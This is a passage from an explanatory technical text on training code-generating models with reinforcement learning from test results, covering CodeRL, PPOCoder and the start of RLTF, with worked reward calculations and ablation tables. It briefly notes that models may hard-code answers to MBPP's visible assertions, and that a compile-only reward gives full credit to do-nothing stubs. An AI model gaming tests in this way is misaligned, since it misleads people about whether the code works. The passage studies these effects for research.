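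Le and colleagues then froze the model's parameters and sampled programs for the training problems, about 20 per problem according to the documentation released with their code. A script ran each program on the problem's tests and recorded one of the four outcomes, from CompileError to PassedTest. The script stopped testing a program at its first failure, which saved time but gave a program that failed one test out of twenty the same label as one that failed all of them.

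An APPS problem that Le and colleagues showed at the NeurIPS conference makes the later steps easier to follow. Allen wants to withdraw *n* dollars in bills of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100 dollars, and the program must print the smallest number of bills. The example tests are 125, which takes three bills, and 43, which takes five. Suppose that this were a training problem and that the model wrote the following program (an invented one):

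```python
n = int(input())
count = 0
for bill in [100, 20, 5, 1]:
    count += n // bill
    n %= bill
print(count)
```

The list lacks the ten-dollar bill. Both example tests still pass, because neither amount requires a ten. One hidden test uses 74, and the program prints 9 instead of the correct answer, 8, so the outcome is FailedTest.

### The reward, measured against a greedy program

Le and colleagues chose the rewards by hand. A program *W* receives

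$$r(W) = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{compile error} \\ -0.6 & \text{runtime error} \\ -0.3 & \text{failed test} \\ +1.0 & \text{all tests passed} \end{cases}$$

The scale ranks failures by how far the program got. Going from a failed test to a pass raises the reward by 1.3, nearly twice the 0.7 difference between a compile error and a failed test.

CodeRL subtracts a baseline from each sampled program's reward. The baseline is the reward of one program that the model writes greedily for the same problem, taking the most probable token at every step. The table gives the difference for every combination of the two rewards.

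| Sampled program | Greedy program: compile error | Greedy: runtime error | Greedy: failed test | Greedy: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile error | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Runtime error | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Failed test | +0.7 | +0.3 | 0 | −1.3 |
| Passed | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.3 | 0 |

If the greedy program crashes because it doesn't convert the input to a number, the difference for the program without the ten-dollar bill is −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training makes this wrong program more probable. Le and colleagues intended this. A model that seldom writes a correct program can at least learn to prefer the better of two failures, and a program that runs to the end is presumably closer to a solution than one that crashes. But training also reinforces the omission of the bill, along with everything else in the program. If the greedy program fails a test instead of crashing, the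 difference is zero and the same sample is not reinforced.

If a sampled program includes the ten and passes while the greedy one omits it, the difference is 1.0 − (−0.3) = +1.3, and the model shifts strongly towards the correct version. If both omit it, or both are correct, the difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from the sample. So on a hard problem, where the greedy program and all twenty samples fail a test, the reward gives the model no direction, just as an all-or-nothing reward would.

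Subtracting a baseline from the rewards makes the gradient less noisy. Suppose that two of 100 samples pass and the other 98 fail a test. Without a baseline, each of the 98 failures slightly lowers the probability of a wrong program, and each of the two passes raises the probability of a correct one. If the baseline is the reward of a greedy program that also fails a test, the 98 failures produce no update, and the two passes each have a weight of 1.3. The expected gradient is the same in both cases, because subtracting a constant from every reward only subtracts a multiple of the average of ∇ log *p(W)* over programs that the model writes. That average is zero, because it equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is always 1.

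That argument holds only with many samples from the current model. CodeRL had about twenty per problem. In the released code, the warm-started model generates the programs, which are saved to disk before reinforcement learning begins. The training is therefore offline, although the formula describes an average over what the current model would write. As the model changes, the old samples represent it less and less well, and the unwanted pushes no longer cancel. The choice of baseline should then affect the result as well as the noise.

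### What the critic says about a token

In the training described so far, every token in a program gets the same reward. Le and colleagues found this too crude for code, where a single misplaced space can break a program. They could not score a half-written program by running it, since only complete programs run. Comparing it with a human solution would bring back the weaknesses of text similarity. So they trained a second network, the critic, to predict the test outcome.

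The critic is a smaller CodeT5. The conference paper specifies the smallest version, but the supplement by Le and colleagues and the released code specify the next size up. The critic reads the problem statement and a program and predicts a probability for each of the four outcomes. It computes a vector for every token of the program, takes the maximum in each dimension across all tokens, and feeds the resulting vector to a final layer. Training is ordinary classification that minimizes −log *p(u | W, D)*, where *u* is the outcome that the test script recorded for program *W* on problem *D*. The training data also includes the human solutions, labelled PassedTest, so the critic sees many programs that work.

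Once the critic has learned this, CodeRL applies its final layer to the vector of one token at a time. That gives four probabilities per token, and CodeRL keeps the one for the outcome that really occurred. Call it *q̂(wₜ)* for the token at position *t*. If *Wˢ* is the sampled program and *Wᵇ* the greedy one, the gradient of the reinforcement-learning loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{rl}} \approx -\big(r(W^s) - r(W^b)\big)\sum_t \hat q(w^s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s_t \mid w^s_{1:t-1}, D)$$

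Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so a positive difference in reward raises the probability of the sampled tokens. The difference sets the direction and size of the update for the whole program, and the critic's probability scales the update for each token.

The program for Allen's withdrawal goes wrong where its list continues from 20 to 5. Suppose the critic gives FailedTest a probability of 0.6 before the 5, because most programs for such problems fail a test, and 0.9 from the 5 onwards. If the greedy program was correct, the difference in reward is −1.3. The earlier tokens then get a weight of −0.78 and the later ones −1.17. This is roughly the desired result, because the wrong token is penalized more than the correct tokens before it.

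But the last line, which prints the count, also gets −1.17, although it is correct. The critic's decoder reads from left to right, so its probability of failure at each token reflects everything up to that token. Once the program contains a visible mistake, that probability stays high to the end. The jump from 0.6 to 0.9 would point to the mistake, but CodeRL uses the probability itself, not the change in it. In many other actor-critic methods, the critic estimates the reward still to come, and a token gets credit or blame for how much it changes that estimate.

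A probability also can't be negative, so the critic can weaken an update but can't turn a penalty into a reward for the good lines of a failed program. When the difference is positive and the program is wrong, the critic's weights give the most reinforcement to the tokens that make failure most certain. Compared with a greedy program that crashed, for example, the same program has a difference of +0.3, so the tokens before the error get +0.18 and the erroneous 5 gets +0.27.

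The critic's training data also never marked where an error was. The labels apply to whole programs, and the single-token probabilities are a by-product of a layer that learned from the combined vector. Le and colleagues report that a critic built on the smallest GPT-2 predicted the outcome of sampled programs with over 75% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without the share of each outcome, since a critic that always answered FailedTest would be right as often as programs fail tests. It also measures how well the critic predicts a program's outcome, not how well it locates bugs.

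After training the critic, CodeRL trained the code-generating model for ten more epochs on the equally weighted sum of two losses, a supervised loss on human solutions and a reinforcement-learning loss on the model's own programs. The released code alternates training steps between human solutions and the model's programs.

### Most variants made the model worse

Le and colleagues compared several ways of continuing training after the warm start. They tested each on the 5,000 APPS test problems with beam search and without critic sampling. The last column gives pass@1 as a number of problems.

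| Further training of CodeT5 | pass@1 (%) | pass@5 (%) | Problems solved at pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (warm start only) | 2.00 | 2.90 | 100 |
| Human solutions only | 1.50 | 2.26 | 75 |
| Human solutions and the model's own programs, all treated as correct | 1.76 | 2.66 | 88 |
| Reinforcement-learning loss only | 1.64 | 2.56 | 82 |
| Both losses, no baseline | 1.36 | 1.94 | 68 |
| Both losses, no critic | 1.62 | 2.44 | 81 |
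| Both losses, token weights that fall steadily along the program | 1.64 | 2.58 | 82 |
| Both losses, baseline and critic | 2.20 | 3.10 | 110 |

Only the complete CodeRL recipe improved on the warm-start model, while every other way of continuing training, including four that used test results, made it solve fewer problems. The size of CodeRL's gain therefore depends on the baseline. Compared with ten more epochs of supervised training, the gain is 0.70 points, from 1.50% to 2.20%. But supervised training had begun to overfit by then, since the loss kept improving while the test score fell. Anyone who noticed this would have stopped at the warm start, and CodeRL's gain over that model is 0.20 points, or ten problems out of 5,000.

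The gain of ten problems is a net figure. With the complete recipe, the number of solved problems fell from 66 to 62 at the introductory level, rose from 31 to 45 at the interview level, and stayed at 3 at the competition level. At least 18 problems therefore went from solved to unsolved or the reverse, and if many more did, a net gain of ten could easily be chance. Le and colleagues give one figure per variant, without a margin of error, so later re-evaluations of CodeRL by other groups matter for judging the size of the effect.

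Results on a second model, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, give some support. The full method raised its score from 1.12% to 1.44%, or from 56 problems to 72, with gains at all three levels of difficulty. More supervised training (1.10%) or the reinforcement-learning loss alone (1.18%) barely changed the score. The full method scored highest on both models, which is better evidence than either difference alone.

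CodeT5 did better when it also trained on its own programs as if they were all correct than when it trained on human solutions alone (1.76% against 1.50%), even though most of those programs were presumably wrong and the training used no test results. Some of the benefit of training on samples may therefore come from more varied text, which slows overfitting. The further gain from 1.76% to 2.20% can be credited to the test results, together with the baseline and the critic that process them. For GPT-Neo, the two gains were 0.02 and 0.32 points, so almost all of its improvement came from using the test results.

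Leaving out the baseline gave the worst result. Le and colleagues explain that absolute rewards heavily penalize every incorrect sample, even one that is better than what the model would otherwise write. This fits the arithmetic above, in which nearly all updates make some program less likely without favouring any particular alternative. They also report vanishing gradients when the reinforcement-learning loss is used alone. The update is zero whenever a sample and the greedy program get the same test outcome, while the supervised loss still trains the model on a human solution for every problem.

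Removing the critic lowered the score by 0.58 points, almost three times the gain over the warm start. This shows that the critic's weights help, but not that they locate errors. The weights are probabilities and so always below 1, which shrinks the reinforcement-learning loss relative to the supervised loss, and that alone might have helped. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the variant with steadily falling weights also shrinks the loss but scored only slightly higher than equal weights (1.64% against 1.62% at pass@1). A more informative control would have given every token in a program the same weight, equal to the critic's average for that program.

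The changes to pre-training improved the results more than the reward did. With only the warm start, CodeT5 scored 1.30% after its original pre-training, 1.56% with the additional Python code, and 2.00% when it was also trained to continue a file. The total gain was 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 from reinforcement learning. The warm-started model that scored 2.00% was already ahead of GPT-J, a supervised model with 6 billion parameters that solved 1.82%.

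### Critic sampling: rewriting programs at test time

For a new problem, only the example tests are available to the trained model, about two per problem in the APPS test set. AlphaCode used such tests to discard programs, and critic sampling also uses them to decide which programs to rewrite.

The model first writes 200 programs, and a script runs them on the example tests. The system then refines the programs that pass, using a second critic that predicts only whether a program passes or fails. This critic estimates the probability of passing after every token, and the system cuts the program at the token where that probability is highest. If the critic gives failure a higher probability than success at an earlier token, the system cuts there instead. The model then writes a new ending for the part that remains, which is called a seed.

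CodeRL divides the original number of samples evenly among the seeds. If four of 200 programs pass the examples, the model continues each of the four seeds 50 times, which again gives 200 programs. Le and colleagues found that one round was enough.

CodeRL rewrites even programs that pass the example tests, because they may still be wrong, like the one without the ten-dollar bill. If the critic's probability peaks just after the 20 in the list, the seed ends there, and some of the 50 continuations may add the missing 10. If the probability peaks at the end of the line, the seed contains the faulty list, and so do all 50 continuations. Slides by Le and colleagues show a case of the first kind for this problem. CodeRL's initial program passed the example tests but failed the hidden ones, and the program after critic sampling passed both. In another published case, the first program was correct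 but too slow, and the rewritten one finished in time. These are chosen examples, so they show that the procedure can work but not how often it does.

In the supplement, Le and colleagues sorted 200 programs per problem by outcome and found that a much larger share passed the example tests than the hidden tests. Many seeds therefore come from false positives, programs that pass the examples but are wrong. The team recommended creating more example tests by altering the existing inputs and outputs.

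In the conference version, if no program for a problem passes the examples, the system skips the second round and returns the first 200 programs. On its website, Salesforce described a fuller version that also repairs failed programs. The critic picks the failed programs with the highest predicted chance of passing, and a repair model rewrites each one using the compiler's error information. If a program for Allen's withdrawal crashed because it never converted its input, the repair model would receive it with the message about the wrong type.

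CodeRL's critic contributes only a ranking to this step, and the information about what went wrong comes from the compiler. Later work trained critics to write that information themselves. A written comment can name the missing bill, whereas CodeRL's critic gives only a single probability per token. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one model to comment on programs and rewards it according to how well a second, fixed model corrects the program after reading the comment. Repeated critique and revision improved results by up to 106.1% in relative terms.

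### The published scores

When Salesforce announced CodeRL, it reported 2.69% pass@1 and 20.98% pass@1000 on APPS, the best results at the time. Both results include critic sampling with repair. The table lists them alongside results obtained with fewer components.

| Results on APPS (%) | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@1000 | 1@1000 | 5@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | 2.00 | 2.90 | – | – | – |
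| After reinforcement learning | 2.20 | 3.10 | 17.78 | 7.71 | – |
| With critic sampling, refining only | 2.57 | 6.21 | 19.36 | 7.83 | 11.61 |
| With critic sampling, refining and repair | 2.69 | 6.81 | 20.98 | 8.48 | 12.62 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 0.20 of the 0.69 points between the warm start and the headline pass@1, and the rest came at test time. Part of the test-time gain may be due to a change in decoding, because the first two rows use beam search for pass@1 and pass@5 while critic sampling draws programs at random. This matters especially for pass@5, which doubles from 3.10% to 6.21%. Beam search tends to return five nearly identical programs, as Bunel and colleagues had seen in Karel, and five independent samples are more likely to include a correct one even without refining.

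The pass@1 scores in the lower rows also reflect more than a single attempt from the problem statement. With critic sampling, CodeRL has already written 200 programs, run them on the example tests and built new ones from the beginnings of those that passed. GPT-J had no access to test results, so comparing its pass@1 with these scores favours CodeRL.

The 1@1000 and 5@1000 columns give a fairer comparison because every system may use the example tests to choose what it submits. With one submission from 1,000 samples, CodeRL with refining solved 7.83% of the problems, against 6.75% for the 12-billion-parameter Codex. Codex remained well ahead on introductory problems (22.78% against 16.52%), but CodeRL led overall because it did better on harder ones. With five submissions, CodeRL solved 11.61%, slightly more than the 11.42% solved by the one-billion-parameter AlphaCode model, which chose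 from 50,000 samples. CodeRL's count of 1,000 leaves out the first-round programs that critic sampling wrote and replaced, so AlphaCode used somewhat less than fifty times as many samples.

Critic sampling hardly improved 1@1000. Refining raised it from 7.71% to 7.83%, while pass@1000 rose from 17.78% to 19.36%. Le and colleagues attributed the small gain to the larger number of programs that pass the example tests after refining, which leaves more options to choose from. But when the system picks one of these programs at random, its chance of success depends only on the share that are correct. Refining probably added correct and incorrect programs in about the same proportion as before. Le and colleagues suggested ranking the candidates before submitting them as a remedy.

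AlphaCode's filtering technique added 5.5 points to the score of CodeRL's model, over 25 times what reinforcement learning had added to pass@1. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 2.20% of the problems with its top program, and 7.71% when the system drew 1,000 samples and submitted one that passed the examples.

The training seems to help more when more samples are drawn. Le and colleagues compared models with and without reinforcement learning on competition-level problems, using random sampling without critic sampling. The gap widened as the number of samples grew from 1 to 200, for both CodeT5 and GPT-J. They attribute this to training on the model's own varied programs, which they think keeps its output diverse. In Karel, Bunel and colleagues had seen the opposite, with the training helping less as the number of samples grew.

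Le and colleagues also tested CodeRL on MBPP, the collection of short Python tasks, without training it on any of them. It solved 63.0% of the tasks within 80 samples, compared with 61.4% for Austin and colleagues' fine-tuned 137-billion-parameter model. Le and colleagues report in their supplement that the warm-started model already solved 60.2%, so here too most of the performance came from before reinforcement learning. They also note that models may very occasionally hard-code the answers, since MBPP prompts include the assertions used to judge the solutions.

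## PPOCoder: adding code-structure terms to the execution reward

When the greedy program and all the samples for a problem failed a test, CodeRL's reward gave the model no information about how to improve. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to address this by also comparing each sample with a known solution. The reward in PPOCoder, their system from Virginia Tech, has four parts: the result from the compiler or the tests, the match between the sample's syntax tree and the solution's, the match between their data-flow graphs, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They applied PPOCoder to code completion, translation between programming languages, and program synthesis from a problem statement. The reward depended on passing tests only in program synthesis.

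### Comparing the structure of two programs

Suppose that the task is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* and that the dataset contains this solution, the reference:

```python
def total(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(n + 1):
        s += i
    return s
```

A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest. Here the function is at the top, and beneath it are the assignment `s = 0`, the loop and the return statement. The loop contains the call to `range`, which contains the addition `n + 1`, and the update of *s*. That makes seven constructs. Each of them, together with everything beneath it, is a sub-tree. (A real parser adds further nodes, so these counts are simplified.)

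A data-flow graph shows where each variable gets its value. Its nodes are the variables, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the second takes its value from the first. In the example, *i* gets its value from *n*, and *s* from *i* and its own earlier value, so the graph has three arrows.

Shojaee and colleagues took both comparisons from a metric for grading generated code, which Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *CodeBLEU*. If *ŷ* is the model's program and *y* the reference, the two scores are

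$$R_{\text{ast}} = \frac{\text{sub-trees of } y \text{ that also occur in } \hat y}{\text{all sub-trees of } y} \qquad R_{\text{dfg}} = \frac{\text{arrows of } y \text{ that also occur in } \hat y}{\text{all arrows of } y}$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The tree comparison omits the leaves, which hold the names, and the data-flow comparison renames variables by order of appearance. Calling a running total *t* instead of *s* therefore doesn't lower either score.

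If the model writes `range(n)` instead of `range(n + 1)`, the last number is missing from the sum. The sub-tree for the addition is gone, and those for the call, the loop and the function no longer match because they contained it. Three of the seven sub-trees still match, so *R*_ast is 0.43. All three arrows in the data-flow graph still match, so *R*_dfg is 1. The data-flow score catches other mistakes, such as Ren and colleagues' example of a function for the mean of an array that returns the wrong one of two variables. Its syntax tree matches the reference, but its data-flow graph does not.

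### The full reward and the KL penalty

The last part of the reward uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If *π* is the model in training and *ρ* the model from which training began, the divergence for the next token *a* is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

Suppose that, after `s =`, the starting model gave token 0 a probability of 0.6 and token 1 a probability of 0.4, and that training changed these to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. It would be zero if the two models agreed. PPOCoder estimates it from the token the model wrote, as log *π* − log *ρ*. This gives 0.41 if the model writes 0 and −1.39 if it writes 1, and the average over many samples is again 0.23.

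The reward for the token at position *t* is

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_{<t}, x)}{\rho(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_{<t}, x)} \;+\; \begin{cases} R_{\text{cs}} + R_{\text{ast}} + R_{\text{dfg}} & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{before it} \end{cases}$$

where *x* is the problem statement or source program and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. With tests, *R*_cs follows CodeRL's four-level scale from −1 to +1. Without tests it is +1 for a program that compiles and −1 for one that does not.

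PPOCoder uses a KL penalty to stop the model from forgetting what it learned before reinforcement learning, whereas CodeRL used a supervised loss for this. Shojaee and colleagues argue that continued training on human solutions leads to memorization. They set *β* to 0.05 for program synthesis. At that value, the penalty lowers a program's reward by 0.69 if twenty of its tokens have doubled in probability, which is about half the difference in reward between failing a test and passing.

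### What PPO adds to the policy gradient

The plain policy gradient multiplies the log-probability of every token by the program's reward. PPOCoder uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI published in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO changes the multiplier for each token and the size of the update step.

PPOCoder's critic estimates the value *V* of an unfinished program, meaning the reward still to come. The advantage compares what happened with that estimate. Its building block is

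$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where *s_t* is the text before token *t*, and *γ*, a discount on later rewards, is 1 in all of PPOCoder's experiments. Take the program for Allen's withdrawal, which fails a test because its list of bills lacks the ten. Leaving aside the matching terms and the KL penalty, its reward is −0.3 at the last token. Suppose that the critic predicts +0.2 for every beginning of the program up to the 20 and −0.3 once the 5 has followed. Then *δ* is −0.5 for the 5 and 0 for every other token.

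The paper's pseudocode uses *δ_t* as the advantage, so only the 5 is penalized. The formula in the text sums *δ* from the current token to the end, so the correct tokens before the 5 also get a penalty of −0.5. Either way, the line that prints the count gets an advantage of 0, whereas CodeRL penalized it as heavily as the 5. This works only if the critic has learned to detect the missing bill.

The other change matters because PPO makes several updates from one batch of programs. After the first update, the model that wrote the programs is no longer the model in training. PPO corrects for this with the ratio *c_t* of the token's new probability to its old one, and limits the ratio's influence:

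$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \min\big(c_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(c_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

Here *A_t* is the advantage, and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. PPOCoder uses *ε* = 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.40 and an advantage of +1. Raising its probability to 0.48 raises the objective from 1 to 1.2. At 0.50 the ratio is 1.25, but the objective stays at 1.2, so there is no incentive to raise the probability further. If the advantage is −1 and the probability has risen to 0.50, the minimum is the unclipped −1.25, and training still lowers the probability.

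Clipping removes the incentive for a large step, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that it does not limit the ratio itself. Updates driven by other tokens can still push a token's probability above 0.48. Even so, removing the incentive seems to matter a great deal in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. They measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

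The PPOCoder paper prints *c_t* as a ratio of log-probabilities, which cannot be right. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so raising a token's probability from 0.40 to 0.50 would lower the ratio from 1 to 0.76, and training would make good tokens less likely. The usual calculation, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), subtracts the old log-probability from the new one and exponentiates the difference. The printed formula is presumably a slip, since PPOCoder's models improved.

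### Two tasks rewarded for compiling, one for passing tests

For each of the three tasks, Shojaee and colleagues started from a CodeT5 model they had already fine-tuned on human code for that task. The model generated new programs during training, whereas CodeRL used samples saved beforehand.

| Task | Training data | *R*_cs rewards | Programs sampled per example | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 40,000 Python functions | compiling | 3 | 0.1 |
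| Translation | program pairs in six languages | compiling | 10 to 100 | 0.01 |
| Synthesis | APPS | passing all tests | 5 | 0.05 |

In the completion task, the model had to write the last 25 tokens of a Python function. The share of completed functions that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, while the share identical to the original hardly changed (42.61% and 42.63%). Since every original function compiled, the share of non-identical completions that compiled rose from about 17% to about 96%. Shojaee and colleagues take the steady similarity scores as evidence that the model had not simply learned to write trivial code. That seems fair, but without tests nobody knows how many of the newly compiling completions do what the function was meant to do.

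The translation data came from a tutorial website, and Shojaee and colleagues kept only pairs in which both programs compiled. Compilation rates rose by 6.1 to 22.2 points, depending on the language. They also evaluated the translation models on TransCoder, a separate set of C++, Java and Python functions, some with unit tests. About 30% of the test functions also appeared in the training data, and they removed these before the evaluation.

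| Outcome on TransCoder (%) | CodeT5 | PPOCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 31.9 | 56.3 |
| Compile error | 43.2 | 13.3 |
| Runtime error | 11.1 | 11.5 |
| Failed a test | 9.95 | 13.4 |
| Timeout | 4.05 | 5.6 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that a reward without tests can improve correctness. Compile errors fell by 29.9 points and passes rose by 24.4, so most of the gain in compiling programs was also a gain in correct ones. Among programs that compiled, the share that passed also rose, from 56% to 65%. Fixing the syntax may have been enough so often because the input to a translation model already contains the whole algorithm in another language, which helps much more than a problem statement does.

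On APPS, where the reward used tests, PPOCoder raised pass@1 from CodeT5's 1.30% to 1.74%, or from 65 to 87 of 5,000 problems. Shojaee and colleagues list CodeRL at 1.71%, one or two problems fewer than PPOCoder. Le and colleagues had published higher figures for CodeRL, and the APPS comparison is in dispute.

Without further training, the APPS model solved 68.2% of the MBPP tasks within 80 samples, compared with 63.0% for CodeRL. Shojaee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the KL penalty, which replaced the supervised loss, and to PPO's more stable updates. But the two systems also used different rewards and sampling methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

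### Which reward terms did the work

The ablations come closer to an answer. Shojaee and colleagues trained versions of the model with some reward terms removed, but always kept the KL penalty. The table shows their results for translation from Java to Python, where *R*_cs rewarded compiling, and for MBPP. The models evaluated on MBPP were trained on APPS, where *R*_cs rewarded passing tests. A dash means the paper gives no number.

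| Terms in the reward | Java to Python, compiles (%) | MBPP, compiles (%) | MBPP, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 60.6 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Compiler or test result | – | 71.2 | 16.4 |
| Result and data flow | 73.2 | 75.4 | 21.2 |
| Result and syntax tree | 87.4 | 90.2 | 18.3 |
| Result, data flow and syntax tree | 92.1 | 96.5 | 26.1 |
| Data flow only | 67.4 | – | – |
| Syntax tree only | 80.1 | – | – |
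| Data flow and syntax tree | 87.9 | – | – |

In translation, most of the improvement in compilation rate came without compiler feedback, which is surprising for a method described in its title as execution-based. Rewarding similarity to the reference raised the rate from 60.6% to 87.9%, and adding compiler feedback raised it to 92.1%. The result is less surprising given that all the references compile and a syntax error usually breaks several sub-trees. The tree score therefore gives partial credit for correct syntax, while the compiler only passes or fails the whole program.

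On MBPP, the test results alone raised pass@1 by 13.0 points, and the two matching terms added another 9.7. The syntax term raised the compilation rate by 19.0 points but pass@1 by only 1.9, while the data-flow term raised compilation by 4.2 and pass@1 by 4.8. Shojaee and colleagues stress that compilation rate and pass@1 generally rise together, but a program can have the right syntactic structure and still compute the wrong result, and the data-flow term at least accounts for dependencies between variables. The paper gives one figure per variant, so a difference of two or three points may be chance.

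Other ablations, which the paper shows mostly as plots, support the choice of algorithm. In code translation, REINFORCE alone improved on CodeT5, adding a value estimate helped further, and PPO did best. Removing the KL penalty lowered the compilation rate. Always taking the most likely token gave too little variety, but sampling from the entire vocabulary also hurt results, and the model usually sampled from the five most likely tokens.

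### Correct programs that do not resemble the reference

The matching terms distinguish between samples even when all of them fail a test, because some are closer to the reference than others. They also discourage degenerate output. A compile-only reward gives +1 to both a complete translation and a stub that compiles but does nothing, whereas the matching terms give the stub very little credit.

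The cost appears when a problem has more than one good solution. The sum of the numbers from 1 to *n* also has a formula:

```python
def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

This program is correct and faster than the loop. But the only sub-tree it shares with the reference is the addition `n + 1`, and none of its variables gets its value from another. The table compares its reward, without the KL penalty, with the rewards of the reference and two wrong loops. The first wrong loop starts from `s = 1`, so every answer is too large by one. That number is a leaf of the tree, so the change affects neither matching term.

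| Program | Correct? | Tests | Syntax tree | Data flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference loop | yes | +1 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Formula | yes | +1 | 0.14 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Loop starting from `s = 1` | no | −0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1.70 |
| Loop over `range(n)` | no | −0.3 | 0.43 | 1 | 1.13 |

The wrong loop that starts from 1 gets a higher reward than the correct formula, and the other wrong loop gets nearly as much, because PPOCoder adds the terms without weights. Passing all the tests instead of failing one adds 1.3 to the reward, but the matching terms together can add up to 2. A wrong program with a perfect match therefore gets a higher reward than any correct program whose two matching scores add up to less than 0.7. To some extent this brings back program aliasing, which Bunel and colleagues had hoped to avoid by using reinforcement learning, although variable names no longer matter.

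*CODE-DITING* (2025) lists this problem as a general fault of metrics that compare code with a reference. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, reduces it by comparing each program with several references and keeping the best score. PPOCoder's formulas use one reference at a time, even though APPS has many human solutions for each problem. In the original case for CodeBLEU, Ren and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 or more between the two matching scores and human ratings, but these were based on the average scores of three or four systems per task. They don't settle whether the scores work as a reward, which has the harder task of ranking single programs for the same problem.

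PPOCoder's results do not directly show any harm from the matching terms. The terms raised pass@1 on MBPP, where the model had trained on none of the reference solutions, so the model learned something more general than copying. In translation, the overall CodeBLEU score changed by less than a point for each language, although the reward included two of CodeBLEU's components. If the model had been abandoning other correct designs in favour of the reference, one would expect its outputs to resemble the reference more. However, these scores are averages, and most of the models' outputs were wrong to begin with. Nobody counted how many correct programs with a different structure the models wrote before and after training. MBPP's short tasks also leave less room for different algorithms than contest problems do, and the paper has no ablation of the matching terms on APPS.

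I suspect that adding the matching terms was worthwhile for CodeT5 but becomes less so as models improve. A model that solves under 2% of problems on its first attempt rarely writes a correct but unusual program that the reward could undervalue, and nearly all of its samples are failures that need ranking. For a model that is right half the time, the tests already separate good samples from bad, and the matching terms mostly add a preference for one design.

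Resemblance to reference code is still used as a reward for repairing existing software. *SWE-RL* (2025) scored a model's patch, a proposed change to the code, by its textual similarity to the developers' patch. This worked better than rewarding only exact matches, a reward that stayed near zero throughout training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that similarity scores below 0.5 tended to be unreliable, while a language model's judgement of whether two patches meant the same thing remained useful. A correct patch written differently from the developers' would often score below 0.5.

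## RLTF: fresh samples, located errors and partial credit

CodeRL gave a program that failed one test out of twenty the same reward as one that failed all twenty, and PPOCoder could tell the two apart only by comparing them with a reference solution. A test run supplies more detail than either system used. When a Python program crashes, the error message gives the line number where it stopped, and when a program runs to the end, a script can count the tests it passed. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning from unit test feedback, turned both into rewards. The team, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, started from CodeT5, as the two earlier systems had, and trained the model on programs it generated as training went on, rather than on a set saved beforehand.

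### Writing and training at the same time

RLTF runs two copies of the model with shared parameters. One copy writes programs for the APPS training problems, and a script runs them on the tests. The other copy trains. The problem statements, programs and test results go into a buffer, where new entries push out the oldest. The buffer holds 6,400 programs, and the team refreshed it every 50 training steps. Training began once the starting model had filled the buffer. Half of the steps used human solutions, as in CodeRL, and the other half used reinforcement learning on programs from the buffer. If each of the eight processors takes 32 programs per step, the 25 reinforcement-learning steps between refreshes use 6,400 programs, as many as the buffer holds.

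One machine with eight V100 processors trained the model for about 24 hours, while three more machines of the same kind only generated sample programs. Liu and colleagues consider this much sampling acceptable because a failed test has almost no consequences, unlike a failed experiment in healthcare or autonomous driving. They first had to repair the APPS test script. Some generated programs caused a segmentation fault, a crash that Python's error handling cannot catch, which made the script hang and stopped the supply of new samples. They solved the problem by running each test in a separate process.

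Fresh samples matter because the policy gradient is an average over programs that the current model would write. Suppose training lowers the probability of a wrong program from 2% to 0.02%. If the model generates new samples as it trains, that program now appears a hundredth as often, so training penalizes it less. In a fixed set of samples, it appears as often as before, so training keeps lowering the probability of a program that the model now rarely writes.

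A fixed set of samples also lacks the mistakes that the model makes later in training. At first, the model might write a program that doesn't convert the input for Allen's withdrawal into a number, so the program crashes before it counts any bills. Once the model has learned to convert the input, its programs may leave the ten-dollar bill off the list, and only new samples contain that mistake.

The programs in the buffer still come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained. PPO corrects for this delay with the ratio of new to old probabilities, but RLTF's loss does not. Liu and colleagues describe both CodeRL and PPOCoder as offline. That fits CodeRL, but Shojaee and colleagues' PPOCoder also sampled new programs during training, so RLTF is closer to PPOCoder in this respect than Liu and colleagues suggest.

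### From an error message to a penalty on one line

RLTF adds three reinforcement-learning losses to the supervised loss on human solutions. All three have the same form:

$$L = -R(W) \sum_{t=S}^{E} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, D)$$

Here *R(W)* is the reward, which applies to the code from position *S* through position *E*. The three signals set these quantities differently.

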